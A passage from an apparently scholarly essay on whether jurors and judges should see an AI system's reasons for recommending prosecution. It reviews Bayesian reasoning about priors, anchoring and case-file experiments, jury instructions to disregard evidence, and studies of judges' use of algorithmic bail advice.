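Donnelly and Friedman agree that the whole case may be weaker after a search, even though the DNA evidence is not. There may be little other evidence against the accused. In *R v Adams*, an English rape case, the victim did not pick Adams out of a line-up and said he looked much older than her attacker. His girlfriend also gave him an alibi. Evidence that police gather after a match may also be less reliable, because officers and witnesses who know about the match may see what they expect to see.

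If a justification disclosed the search, a defence lawyer could therefore use it to attack a later identification. But the disclosure might also suggest that the accused has a criminal record, since the police already had their profile. Donnelly and Friedman recognise that some defendants will want the jury to know about the search. They also see some reason to let prosecutors mention it, so that jurors understand how the police found the accused.

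Their reasoning does not carry over easily to an AI system that searches phone or bank records for suspicious behaviour. With DNA, experts can estimate how rare a profile is, and the person who left the traces should match. With a pattern of payments, it may not be known how rare the pattern is or whether a guilty person would show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical abuse case in which a prosecutor shows that a child rocks back and forth, which only 3 percent of children who have not been abused do. If 3 percent of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence of abuse. Likewise, a payment pattern that is rare among innocent people may be just as rare among guilty ones.

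### Whether a charge is itself evidence of guilt

The prior odds in the DNA example treat the accused as one man among millions. But jurors also know that a prosecutor chose to charge him, and prosecutors do not choose at random. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, says that roughly 80 percent of people who go to trial are convicted, and infers from estimates of wrongful convictions that most defendants are guilty. *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, the abstract of an academic talk, argues that if prior odds reflect what a person knows, being selected for prosecution has to count as evidence of guilt, which violates the presumption of innocence.

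People do seem to treat a decision to prosecute as a sign of guilt. *Jurors' Presumption of Innocence* (Scurich and John, 2017) reports an experiment in which mock jurors thought a suspect more likely to be guilty if a detective had referred the case to the district attorney, or if the suspect had been formally charged, than if the suspect had merely been named. Instructing them to presume innocence reduced their belief in guilt. Their beliefs about guilt before they heard the evidence helped predict their verdicts, even after controlling for their beliefs at the end.

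Much of what a charge seems to prove comes from evidence that jurors will hear anyway. A reader who replied to Laudan's essay made this point with the rule P(H|E,E) = P(H|E), which means that learning the same evidence a second time should not change a probability. If the footage persuaded the prosecutor, jurors who raise the odds of guilt because of the charge, and raise them again when they watch the footage, have counted it twice. Beyond the trial evidence, the charge can reflect only evidence that the prosecutor alone saw and the prosecutor's skill at picking sound cases. That may be real information, but the presumption of innocence requires jurors to do without it.

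The prior odds that the presumption of innocence requires are less clear. *On Rational Jurisprudence (2022)* quotes *State v. Skipper*, in which the Supreme Court of Connecticut reasoned that the prior probability of guilt might have to be zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could prove guilt, and the court concluded that Bayes' rule was inconsistent with the presumption. Donnelly and Friedman avoid this result by treating everyone not eliminated by investigators as a possible culprit. Each person's odds of guilt are then very low before the evidence is considered, but they are above zero, so evidence can still change them.

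At the other extreme, Posner (1999) proposed in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that an unbiased fact-finder should start with odds of 1 to 1. Friedman objects that a claim does not have a 50% chance of being true just because someone has made it. For example, nobody would give even odds that a fair die will land on a particular face. He also argues that starting with even odds is incompatible with the presumption of innocence.

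In the pharmacy example, a juror who starts at odds of 1 to 1 and hears evidence with a ratio of 12 finishes at 12 to 1, or 92 percent. The juror who started at 1 to 4 and wrongly gave the recommendation a ratio of 4 finished at the same odds, so the mistake had the same effect as starting at even odds.

Odds of 1 to 4 would still be far too high for a stranger picked at random. They make sense only if they already reflect the undisputed fact that the woman left with unpaid goods in her coat. The ratio of 12 must then leave that fact out, or the juror will also count that fact twice.

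Some Bayesian scholars would set the prior probability of guilt at 1/N, where N is the number of people who could have committed the crime. Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence* describes how Donnelly used a similar method in court. He started from about 150,000 local men and a 75 percent chance that the culprit was one of them, and suggested a prior of about 1 in 200,000.

One objection is that N varies from case to case, so an accused person in a large city starts with a lower probability of guilt than one on a small ship. In *Determining the Base Rate for Guilt*, Dahlman (2018) explored several ways to define the group of possible culprits and found that each seriously compromises a basic principle of criminal justice. The method also doesn't help in the pharmacy case, where everyone agrees who took the goods and the dispute is about what she intended.

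Laudan thinks it is a mistake to put a number on the presumption of innocence. He argues that jurors can't make themselves believe a stranger is innocent, but can easily accept that they have not yet seen any proof of guilt. For him, the presumption only tells jurors to ignore the fact that the accused is on trial because some people in the legal system believe the accused is guilty. An AI recommendation that led to the charge is like those beliefs, so on Laudan's view jurors should ignore it too, however accurate the system is.

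*Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* still uses numbers but does not require everyone to agree on the same prior odds. A fact-finder should ask whether someone with different but reasonable prior odds would still have enough doubt to acquit. If prior odds of 1 to 20 were also reasonable in the pharmacy case, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 would bring the chance of guilt to only 38 percent, and the fact-finder should acquit the woman.

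### Reasons that point to a missed inference

Unlike a bare recommendation, which gives jurors nothing to check, reasons can show them something they overlooked in the evidence. Suppose the woman's phone record is in evidence and shows that the distracting call ended at 2:05, while her receipt for the shampoo is timed at 2:14. Nobody in court compares the two. A memo that did so would show that she finished the call nine minutes before she paid for one item and left with the others, and jurors could confirm this from the documents. They might then give the trial evidence a ratio of 20 instead of 12, which would raise the chance of guilt from 75 to 83 percent, although the recommendation itself would still have a ratio of 1.

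A new analysis of old evidence can overturn a conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Barry George, whom an English jury convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The key evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. Jurors heard that such a particle was unlikely to be there if he had not fired the gun, but not how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which meant the particle favoured neither explanation, and George won his appeal in 2007. Researchers later found that this analysis also had problems, because the expert had not been consistent about which explanations he was comparing. They could discover this because the trial transcript recorded his answers under questioning.

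An inference that jurors can check is equally good whoever suggests it. The prosecutor could compare the phone record with the receipt in a closing speech, and the woman's lawyer could answer that she put the cosmetics in her coat during the call and then forgot them. The memo would help jurors only when it contained a good argument that neither lawyer made, which must sometimes happen.

But a memo can mislead jurors even if every argument in it is sound. Suppose the lawyers have overlooked three points against the woman and three in her favour, and a system that leans towards prosecution reports all three against her but only one in her favour. Jurors could check each point, find it correct, and still end up surer of her guilt than all the evidence justifies.

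## Anchoring: what happens when fact-finders learn the prosecution's view

A recommendation to prosecute can change a verdict even if it deserves no weight. Only experiments can show how much jurors and judges are influenced by learning that the state favoured prosecution. Researchers do not appear to have run the most direct experiment, which would show a prosecutor's written reasons for charging to some fact-finders and hide them from others. They have tested the effects of sentencing demands, investigation files, prosecutors' success rates and evidence that a judge has excluded. The information in all these experiments came from people or from dice, so they did not test any extra influence that software might have.

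### Sentences that follow a number

The German psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked lawyers to pass sentence in invented but realistic cases. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich 2006) describes an experiment with practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants judged whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand chose longer sentences.

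Some participants might not have believed the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers produced the prosecution's demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Those who rolled nine chose sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose about five. Yet 79 percent said the number had been irrelevant to their decision.

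*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports a third experiment, in which a journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. Sentences were again longer when the number was higher. In related work, a heckler in the courtroom and a first-year computer science student playing the prosecutor influenced sentences in the same way. Even defence lawyers moved their own proposals towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. The defence's answer to a charging memo may therefore fail to cancel out its influence, because the memo may already have shaped that answer.

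These experiments were small. The three from 2006 had between 39 and 52 participants each. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. A d of 0.58 means a typical person who saw a high number gave a higher answer than about 72 percent of those who saw none.

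| Group of results | Number compared with no number | High number compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Civil cases | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Criminal cases | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Journals more readily accept striking results, and this publication bias makes an effect look bigger than it is. The figures corrected for this bias are lower but still substantial. The differences between laypeople and professionals, and between civil and criminal cases, could be due to chance.

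Numbers with no bearing on the case had almost as much influence as relevant ones (0.52 against 0.59 when compared with giving no number). A judge who told jurors that an AI system's score was irrelevant could not count on this to stop the score from influencing them. Very high numbers had less influence than moderate ones, though this difference was also uncertain. A score of 78 might therefore do more harm than a score of 99, which jurors could find hard to believe.

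*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers a much larger body of research, most of it outside the law. Its 2,601 results show a large average effect even after correction for publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when a number was incidental and participants weren't asked to compare anything with it. A charging score would rarely be incidental, because a juror who saw it would wonder whether it was right.

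### From a sentence to a verdict

Changing a sentence with a number is very different from changing a verdict with a reasoned view. Bystranowski and colleagues included only experiments that measured an amount of money or a length of time, so their analysis contains no evidence about findings of guilt. A judge who has decided that a theft was fairly serious still has to choose a number of months, which the law seldom dictates, and almost any number can help with that choice. A juror chooses between guilty and not guilty, and may become somewhat surer of guilt without reaching the threshold for conviction. For example, a juror who goes from 75 to 80 percent sure should still acquit.

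Psychologists also disagree about what an anchor changes. On one theory, it distorts only the scale on which people answer. A juror who saw the score of 78 might then put the chance that the woman at the pharmacy was guilty at 75 percent instead of 65, but their underlying beliefs and their verdict would stay the same. On a rival theory, people consider whether the anchor might be correct and so recall the facts that fit it. The juror would think of the footage and the hidden goods before the receipt and the phone call, and those facts would still be prominent in their mind when they voted. Bystranowski and colleagues find that the available evidence favours neither theory and suggest that each may explain part of the effect.

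If the second theory is right, written reasons could influence a juror more than a bare score, because they provide the supporting facts that the juror would otherwise have to search for. But a juror can also spot mistakes in written reasons that wouldn't be visible in a bare score. The pharmacy memo might lose its influence once the juror noticed that no camera covered the tills.

A few experiments offer some evidence that a party's number can influence beliefs about what happened. Englich cites research on injury claims in which mock jurors who saw a larger demand for compensation awarded more, and also thought it more probable that the defendant had caused the injury. The size of the demand should not affect their view of causation. However, this research concerns civil claims, where jurors need only decide what is more likely than not.

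Records of real cases are harder to interpret. Sentences and bail decisions tend to follow what prosecutors request, but prosecutors request more in worse cases, so judges who looked only at the facts would often reach similar decisions.

### Judges who read the file before trial

German experiments on the case file come closer to the question of guilt. In Germany, the trial court first decides from the file whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. Bernd Schünemann, a criminal law scholar, suspected that judges who had made this decision could no longer hear the evidence with an open mind. He relied on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant when new information contradicts their beliefs and look for an easy way to remove the conflict. A judge who expects a conviction and then hears a witness support the accused can either give up the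 expectation or decide that the witness is lying. As a result, people overrate information that fits their first view and underrate information that contradicts it, a pattern psychologists call the inertia effect.

Schünemann and the social scientist Wolfgang Bandilla tested this at the University of Mannheim. Barton (1993) describes three of the experiments in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, a lecture to defence lawyers on when to ask a court for further evidence.

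In one experiment, 45 participants acting as judges read either an incriminating investigation file or one that pointed both ways, and stated whether they would send the case to trial. They then all read the same trial record, written to leave the outcome open. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and were more certain of their decisions. Every participant read a file, so the experiment could not show how they would have decided without one.

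In another study, 34 trainee lawyers read the file and then the record of a disputed trial. For some, the record ended with a surprise defence witness, who accused the main prosecution witnesses of lying and plotting against the accused. The trainees who read this testimony convicted more often (80 percent, compared with 68 percent of the others) and rated the prosecution's main witnesses as more credible.

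Those conviction rates are much weaker evidence than they look, because they represent only 12 convictions among 15 trainees and 13 among 19. If two of the 12 had acquitted, the difference would have disappeared. The higher credibility ratings are better evidence because the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Even so, a reader might reasonably have taken a sudden conspiracy story as a sign of a desperate defence.

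In the most relevant experiment, thirty-five judges and prosecutors worked through a long trial record in a computer simulation. Some had received the full investigation file a few days earlier. Near the end of the trial, a defence witness testified in favour of the accused. Participants who had read the file convicted significantly more often than those who had not. They also remembered less of the defence witness's testimony and attributed statements to the witness that the witness had never made.

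With so few participants, a difference in conviction rates has to be large to be statistically significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference was probably at least 25 percentage points. But small experiments that just reach significance often exaggerate the true effect, so this result is not a reliable estimate of how many German convictions the file causes.

Part of the result also has an innocent explanation. A file contains evidence as well as the investigators' opinions, so participants who had read it knew more than the others. If it included convincing material that was not presented at trial, they had some reason to be surer of guilt, although a court is supposed to decide on what it hears at trial. The memory errors are harder to explain this way, because more information about the accused should not make anyone invent statements by a defence witness.

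One of Barton's own objections is that the Mannheim researchers deliberately used doubtful evidence, with prison inmates as witnesses and a defence witness of questionable character. He would expect little or no inertia effect where reliable forensic evidence points clearly one way. This limits the finding to trials with doubtful evidence, but those matter most here, since people with overwhelming evidence against them often plead guilty. The pharmacy case, which depends entirely on what the woman was thinking, is much like the ambiguous cases in the experiments.

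Barton also objects that most members of a German panel do not read the file. Even among the professional judges, often only one studies it in detail, to prepare the case for the others. It is unclear how much this protects the accused, because the judge who has read the file is also likely to be the best prepared when the panel deliberates.

An AI system's justification could influence people less than a full file, because it is much shorter and because jurors would not have helped send the case to trial, so they would have no earlier decision to defend. But it could also influence them more, because it argues for one conclusion from the start, while a file leaves its readers to work out what the evidence means.

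### A larger test with smaller effects

A more recent experiment gave 143 German judges and prosecutors a case in which early evidence pointed to an injured person's father. A second witness then either recognised the father's voice or described a voice that sounded much too young to be his. This testimony could reasonably change how sure participants were of the father's guilt. But the witness had heard the voice in the same circumstances in both versions, so participants should have rated those circumstances the same.

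When the testimony contradicted their suspicion, participants thought the witness had been in a worse position to hear. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Participants did not rate the witness as any less trustworthy or the statement as significantly less reliable.

The researchers repeated the experiment online with 519 students, 227 of whom were studying law. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the witness's circumstances 5.62 on average when the testimony fitted the suspicion and 4.87 when it did not. This time they also rated the statement slightly more reliable when it fitted, at 6.38 compared with 6.11. Law students and other students were about equally biased, and reading two pieces of evidence against the father before the test, rather than one, made no difference.

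This is better evidence that the bias exists than the Mannheim experiments provide, because the samples were bigger and extra knowledge could not justify the outcome. It also suggests that the bias is weaker than those experiments imply. However, the participants read only a short case summary and had nothing at stake. A judge who has worked on a file for weeks might defend a first impression harder, and small distortions in how the judge assesses several witnesses could add up to a different verdict.

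### What jurors make of a prosecutor's record

Jurors can form a view about why someone is on trial without seeing a file. Scurich and John found that mock jurors treat a formal charge as a sign of guilt. Two later experiments used a version of their robbery case to test whether how often the prosecutor wins also matters.

In the first experiment, 200 American adults read that the prosecutor had a conviction rate of either 20 or 80 percent, and then read the same evidence. On average, they put the chance of guilt at 51 percent when the prosecutor's conviction rate was 20 percent, and at 57 percent when it was 80 percent. In the second experiment, 205 participants gave a verdict after reading about a skydiver who died because someone cut her parachute cords, and a love rival accused of killing her. The researchers told them to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt.

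| What participants learned about the prosecutor | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
| Conviction rate of 20 percent | 27 percent |
| Nothing | 45 percent |
| Conviction rate of 80 percent | 51 percent |

The difference between the bottom two rows could easily be chance. Participants reacted strongly to a poor record but hardly at all to a good one. They may have already assumed that prosecutors bring sound cases, and so learned nothing new from a good record.

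The same may be true of advice from an AI system. If jurors already assume that the state thinks its case is strong, learning that a system agreed might change few verdicts, while learning that it had advised against the charge might change many. That would also be the rational response to a system that recommends prosecution in nearly every case. A rule that disclosed the advice only when it opposed the charge could then greatly affect the trials it covered.

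That conclusion depends heavily on one invented murder case. Almost half of the participants convicted without any information about the prosecutor, so a good record had less room to increase convictions than it would have had in a weaker case. Jurors may also be more willing to rely on a memo about the accused's own conduct, which gives them far more information about the case than a prosecutor's success rate in other people's trials.

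### Whether fact-finders can ignore what they have seen

Courts often deal with harmful information by telling people to disregard it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether American judges could do this themselves. They gave judges short written cases. Some judges read a version containing information the law required them to ignore, and others read the same case without it.

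The judges had trouble ignoring one side's demand in settlement talks, a confidential conversation between a client and a lawyer, the sexual history of a woman who had reported a rape, and a claimant's old criminal conviction, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. In the settlement experiments, which Bystranowski and colleagues include in their analysis, the effects were 0.58 in a comparison of 100 judges and 0.86 in one of 75. Both are at least as large as the average for all the studies that compared a number with no number. A settlement demand resembles a charging score in that both express one side's assessment of the case as a figure.

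But the judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained after denying the suspect a lawyer. They also assessed whether police had grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search had found. Criminal judges regularly make both kinds of decision under well-known rules, which may have helped them. They do not yet have that kind of practice with AI recommendations. They might develop it by ruling on enough of them, but these experiments do not show how long that would take or whether it would work.

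Research on jurors has found a similar effect. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Nancy Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and telling jurors to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. The paper also found that evidence had more influence when a lawyer objected to it and the judge let it in, presumably because the argument drew attention to it. A defence lawyer who objected to a charging memo in front of the jury and lost could therefore make matters worse, and would do better to object before the trial or while the jury was out of the room.

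The effect also depends on the kind of information. In online experiments with 1,432 American participants, evidence of the accused's bad character, such as an earlier conviction for another crime, never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely, but information from an unauthorised wiretap had a strong effect. Several countermeasures reduced the bias, but none removed it. People may find it easier to ignore information they consider irrelevant than information that seems to reveal what happened. If so, an instruction to ignore an AI system's justification would work least well on the jurors who found it most convincing.

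A judge could give jurors a better reason to disregard an AI memo than to disregard an illegal wiretap. Jurors who hear that police broke the rules may still believe the recording is accurate, and think it unjust to acquit a guilty person because of police misconduct. With the memo, the judge could explain that giving it separate weight would count the trial evidence twice, which appeals to jurors' wish to reach the right answer. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it would be untrue if the system had relied on evidence the jury would not see.

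A memo that jurors keep is also harder to disregard than an answer they hear and should forget, because they may reread it during deliberations or quote it to persuade each other. The experiments mostly involved people deciding alone, so they don't show whether a group would correct the memo's influence or spread it.

### Judges compared with jurors

Legal systems often let judges see material that they keep from juries. The experiments give this practice only weak support. In the analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, professionals were slightly less susceptible to anchoring than laypeople, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the experiment about the father, students without legal training were about as biased as law students. Englich and her colleagues found that experienced judges were as strongly influenced as junior lawyers. The judges differed mainly in feeling more certain of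 their sentences, which could make them less inclined to look for their mistakes.

It is less clear how jurors would respond to an investigation file, since the participants in the Mannheim experiments had legal training. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, explored jurors' first impressions by having 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented cases. For most models, a statement by the defendant left roughly 70 to 80 percent of verdicts unchanged. Wu compares this with human jurors' reluctance to change their minds. But the subjects were not people, and they made separate decisions with and without the statement, so no simulated juror formed an impression and then held on to it.

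Wu also repeats a popular claim that about 80 percent of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements. Lawyers usually attribute the figure to the jury research of Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, but Zeisel later dismissed it as a hoax. The figure is not a sound basis for predicting how an early look at a charging memo would affect jurors.

Judges have two plausible advantages over jurors, even if they resist bias no better. In many countries a higher court can check the reasons judges give for a conviction. A judge who reads many AI justifications may also learn how often the software is wrong, while most jurors will see only one. But an anchored judge can still write proper reasons for a verdict, and the participants who rolled dice did not realise there was anything to correct.

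Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded from German and American experiments that the fairest judge of the evidence would be one who takes an active part in the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither country's system worked that way. A court that followed their advice would keep an AI system's justification from a judge sitting alone as well as from a jury. If its contents needed a ruling before the trial, a different judge would make it.

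## Automation bias: what people do with AI advice that comes with reasons

An AI system's charging memo would be advice from a machine, which none of the anchoring experiments tested. Jurors might trust it more or less because it came from a machine. Whether people in court follow algorithmic advice at all is a separate question from whether they follow it too much, and from whether reasons help them tell good advice from bad.

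How often someone agrees with an AI system doesn't show whether its advice influenced them or whether they relied on it too much. A judge who agrees with the system in 90 cases out of 100 might have made the same 90 decisions without it. To measure the advice's influence, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it. They also need to know when the advice was wrong if they want to measure over-reliance.

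How much an AI's advice should influence someone also depends on the decision. A judge setting bail has good reason to give some weight to a tool that predicts behaviour well. But a recommendation based only on the trial evidence should not influence a juror who has already weighed that evidence correctly.

### A randomised trial of bail advice

Most of the evidence about judges comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go home until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for age and criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

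Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. They believe it was the first randomised trial of such scores in real criminal cases. Court staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The printout listed the person's age, criminal history, scores and the recommendation, so the judge could see what the advice was based on. The judge then chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail.

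Across the first 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. Because staff had calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, their counts show how the judge treated similar cases with and without the advice:

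| What the tool recommended | Cash bail when the judge did not see the advice | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43 percent (149 of 344) | 52 percent (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15 percent (89 of 599) | 11 percent (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25 percent (238 of 943) | 26 percent (243 of 948) |

The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because the advice made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. The rise in the first row is probably real, but the fall in the second could be chance. The judge agreed with the tool in seven cases out of ten without seeing its advice and in three out of four after seeing it, so the high rate of agreement is not in itself evidence of deference. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, removing about a fifth of the disagreements.

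Whether the judge disagreed with the advice too often depends on how good it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who would not. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it, but because the printouts were given out at random, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without them. They found no improvement from showing the judge the advice. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have committed a crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have produced more errors. So in this court, the judge was usually right to keep disagreeing with the tool.

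### Judges who override

Judges elsewhere also override advice freely, with mixed results. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. A low score for a nonviolent offender led to a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These people are nearly alike, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff is probably an effect of the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

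The advice clearly influenced judges, yet they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended keeping out of jail or prison. They were often lenient with young offenders despite high scores, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. They also seemed to use the scores less over the years, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. This is a form of learning that took judges many cases, and most jurors sit on only one.

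However, ignoring a machine's advice does not prove good judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received reports showing a release recommendation, two risk scores and every factor behind them, as well as details the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges.

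The advice influenced these judges, but they often overrode it. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a short summary of the study, reports that they overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

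Because some judges are more lenient than others, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random choices. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

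The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more emphasis on race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants in the unrelated cases that followed.

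A Wisconsin judge did better than the tool, and most judges in another American city did worse than theirs. Neither result suggests that judges simply follow a tool's advice. But judges can resist that advice in selective and harmful ways. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. A jury could likewise accept an AI system's justification more readily against some defendants than others.

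### Advice as protection from blame

Judges may follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 advised them not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could use the change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information.

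The policy also directed judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation also increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges can have learned almost nothing from it in those cases.

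Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge, because whoever designed the system takes part of the blame if someone released on its advice commits a crime. Virginia judges similarly said in interviews that freeing a person who reoffends is far worse for a judge than jailing a person who would not have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the behaviour of released defendants changed little.

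An elected judge trying the pharmacy case without a jury might feel the same pressure. Acquitting a woman after the state's own system had recommended prosecuting her would be harder to defend in public than convicting her. Jurors do not face re-election and seldom have to explain themselves. Their temptation, which the Supreme Court identified in *Caldwell*, is to feel that the decision belongs to someone else.

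Albright's result also shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when the reader already has the information behind it. Cutting the words "the evidence supports a charge" from a memo could therefore reduce its influence, even if the court left the analysis in.

### Where the evidence on judges stands

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on algorithmic advice in bail, sentencing and parole. It concludes that such advice has so far had at most modest effects on judges, who often override it, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Laboratory studies had similar results. In one that the paper describes, participants predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their answers in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice made better predictions than people without it but worse ones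 than the algorithm, so they would have done better by following it more.

These findings are evidence against the view that people simply defer to AI advice, but the review's conclusion is somewhat too reassuring. It does not cite Albright's study, which found a large effect. A small average effect can also result from larger effects in opposite directions that partly cancel out, as in Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive and that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all American. Earlier reviewers rated more than half of one group of 22 studies as at serious risk of bias.

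The larger difficulty is that most risk tools in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas, and the reasons they supply are a list of facts the judge already has. A language model can supply a well-written two-page argument, which judges may find harder to dismiss than a score of 4 out of 6, but the field studies contain no evidence either way.

### Eight judges and the explanation they ignored

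Showing people the reasons for advice is meant to help them see when the advice is unsound. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested this with eight sitting state judges who had 3 to 26.5 years on the bench and already used the PSA. Over video calls, the judges read invented cases based on real ones and thought aloud as they decided whether to release each defendant. They first made a decision after seeing the facts and the tool's recommendation. They could then revise it after seeing counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation.

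The researchers hoped that judges would use these counterfactuals to question the tool. A judge who learned that one old missed court date had changed the advice from phone calls to electronic monitoring might look into that missed date, or trust the tool less. Instead, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. One judge, shown a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two, asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Others could not understand how the record had become both better and worse.

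When the researchers pointed out that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped considering the explanations. One said he or she would do the same thing and "even be more firmly convinced" of having been right. The researchers also gave the last four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea well, but they still did not use it. Only one of the eight described how a counterfactual might matter, saying that a very large jump in the advice after one small change would raise doubts about the arithmetic.

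Yacoby and colleagues attribute the problem to legal training. Lawyers constantly ask what would have happened if the accused had acted differently, but not what a piece of software would have advised about a different person. That explanation fits, but the judges may also have been reluctant to reconsider, because they saw the counterfactuals only after they had announced a decision. The study, with eight judges averaging 4.4 cases each, is also too small to rule out that a minority of judges would use such explanations well.

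For a criminal trial, the misreading is more worrying than the indifference. In the pharmacy case, a counterfactual about the woman's earlier arrest would reveal that arrest to jurors even if the judge had excluded it. If an explanation instead said that a previous conviction would have raised the score, a juror might believe that she had one. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone because of an imaginary conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

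In the interviews, judges also described how they treat unexplained advice. Most said they looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's record, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. But one judge who relied mostly on the facts would accept the advice when the score was very high or very low, and another followed it in close cases for consistency. People's accounts of how little a machine influences them are therefore unreliable, like those of the lawyers who thought the dice had not affected their sentences.

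### When an explanation helps and when it misleads

In two surveys about bail decisions, each of 200 people, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, 2021) found that respondents wanted AI advisers to justify their advice just as human advisers should. However, Yacoby and colleagues cite several experiments outside the courtroom in which explanations made people trust advice more even when the advice was wrong or the explanation did not reflect how the system worked.

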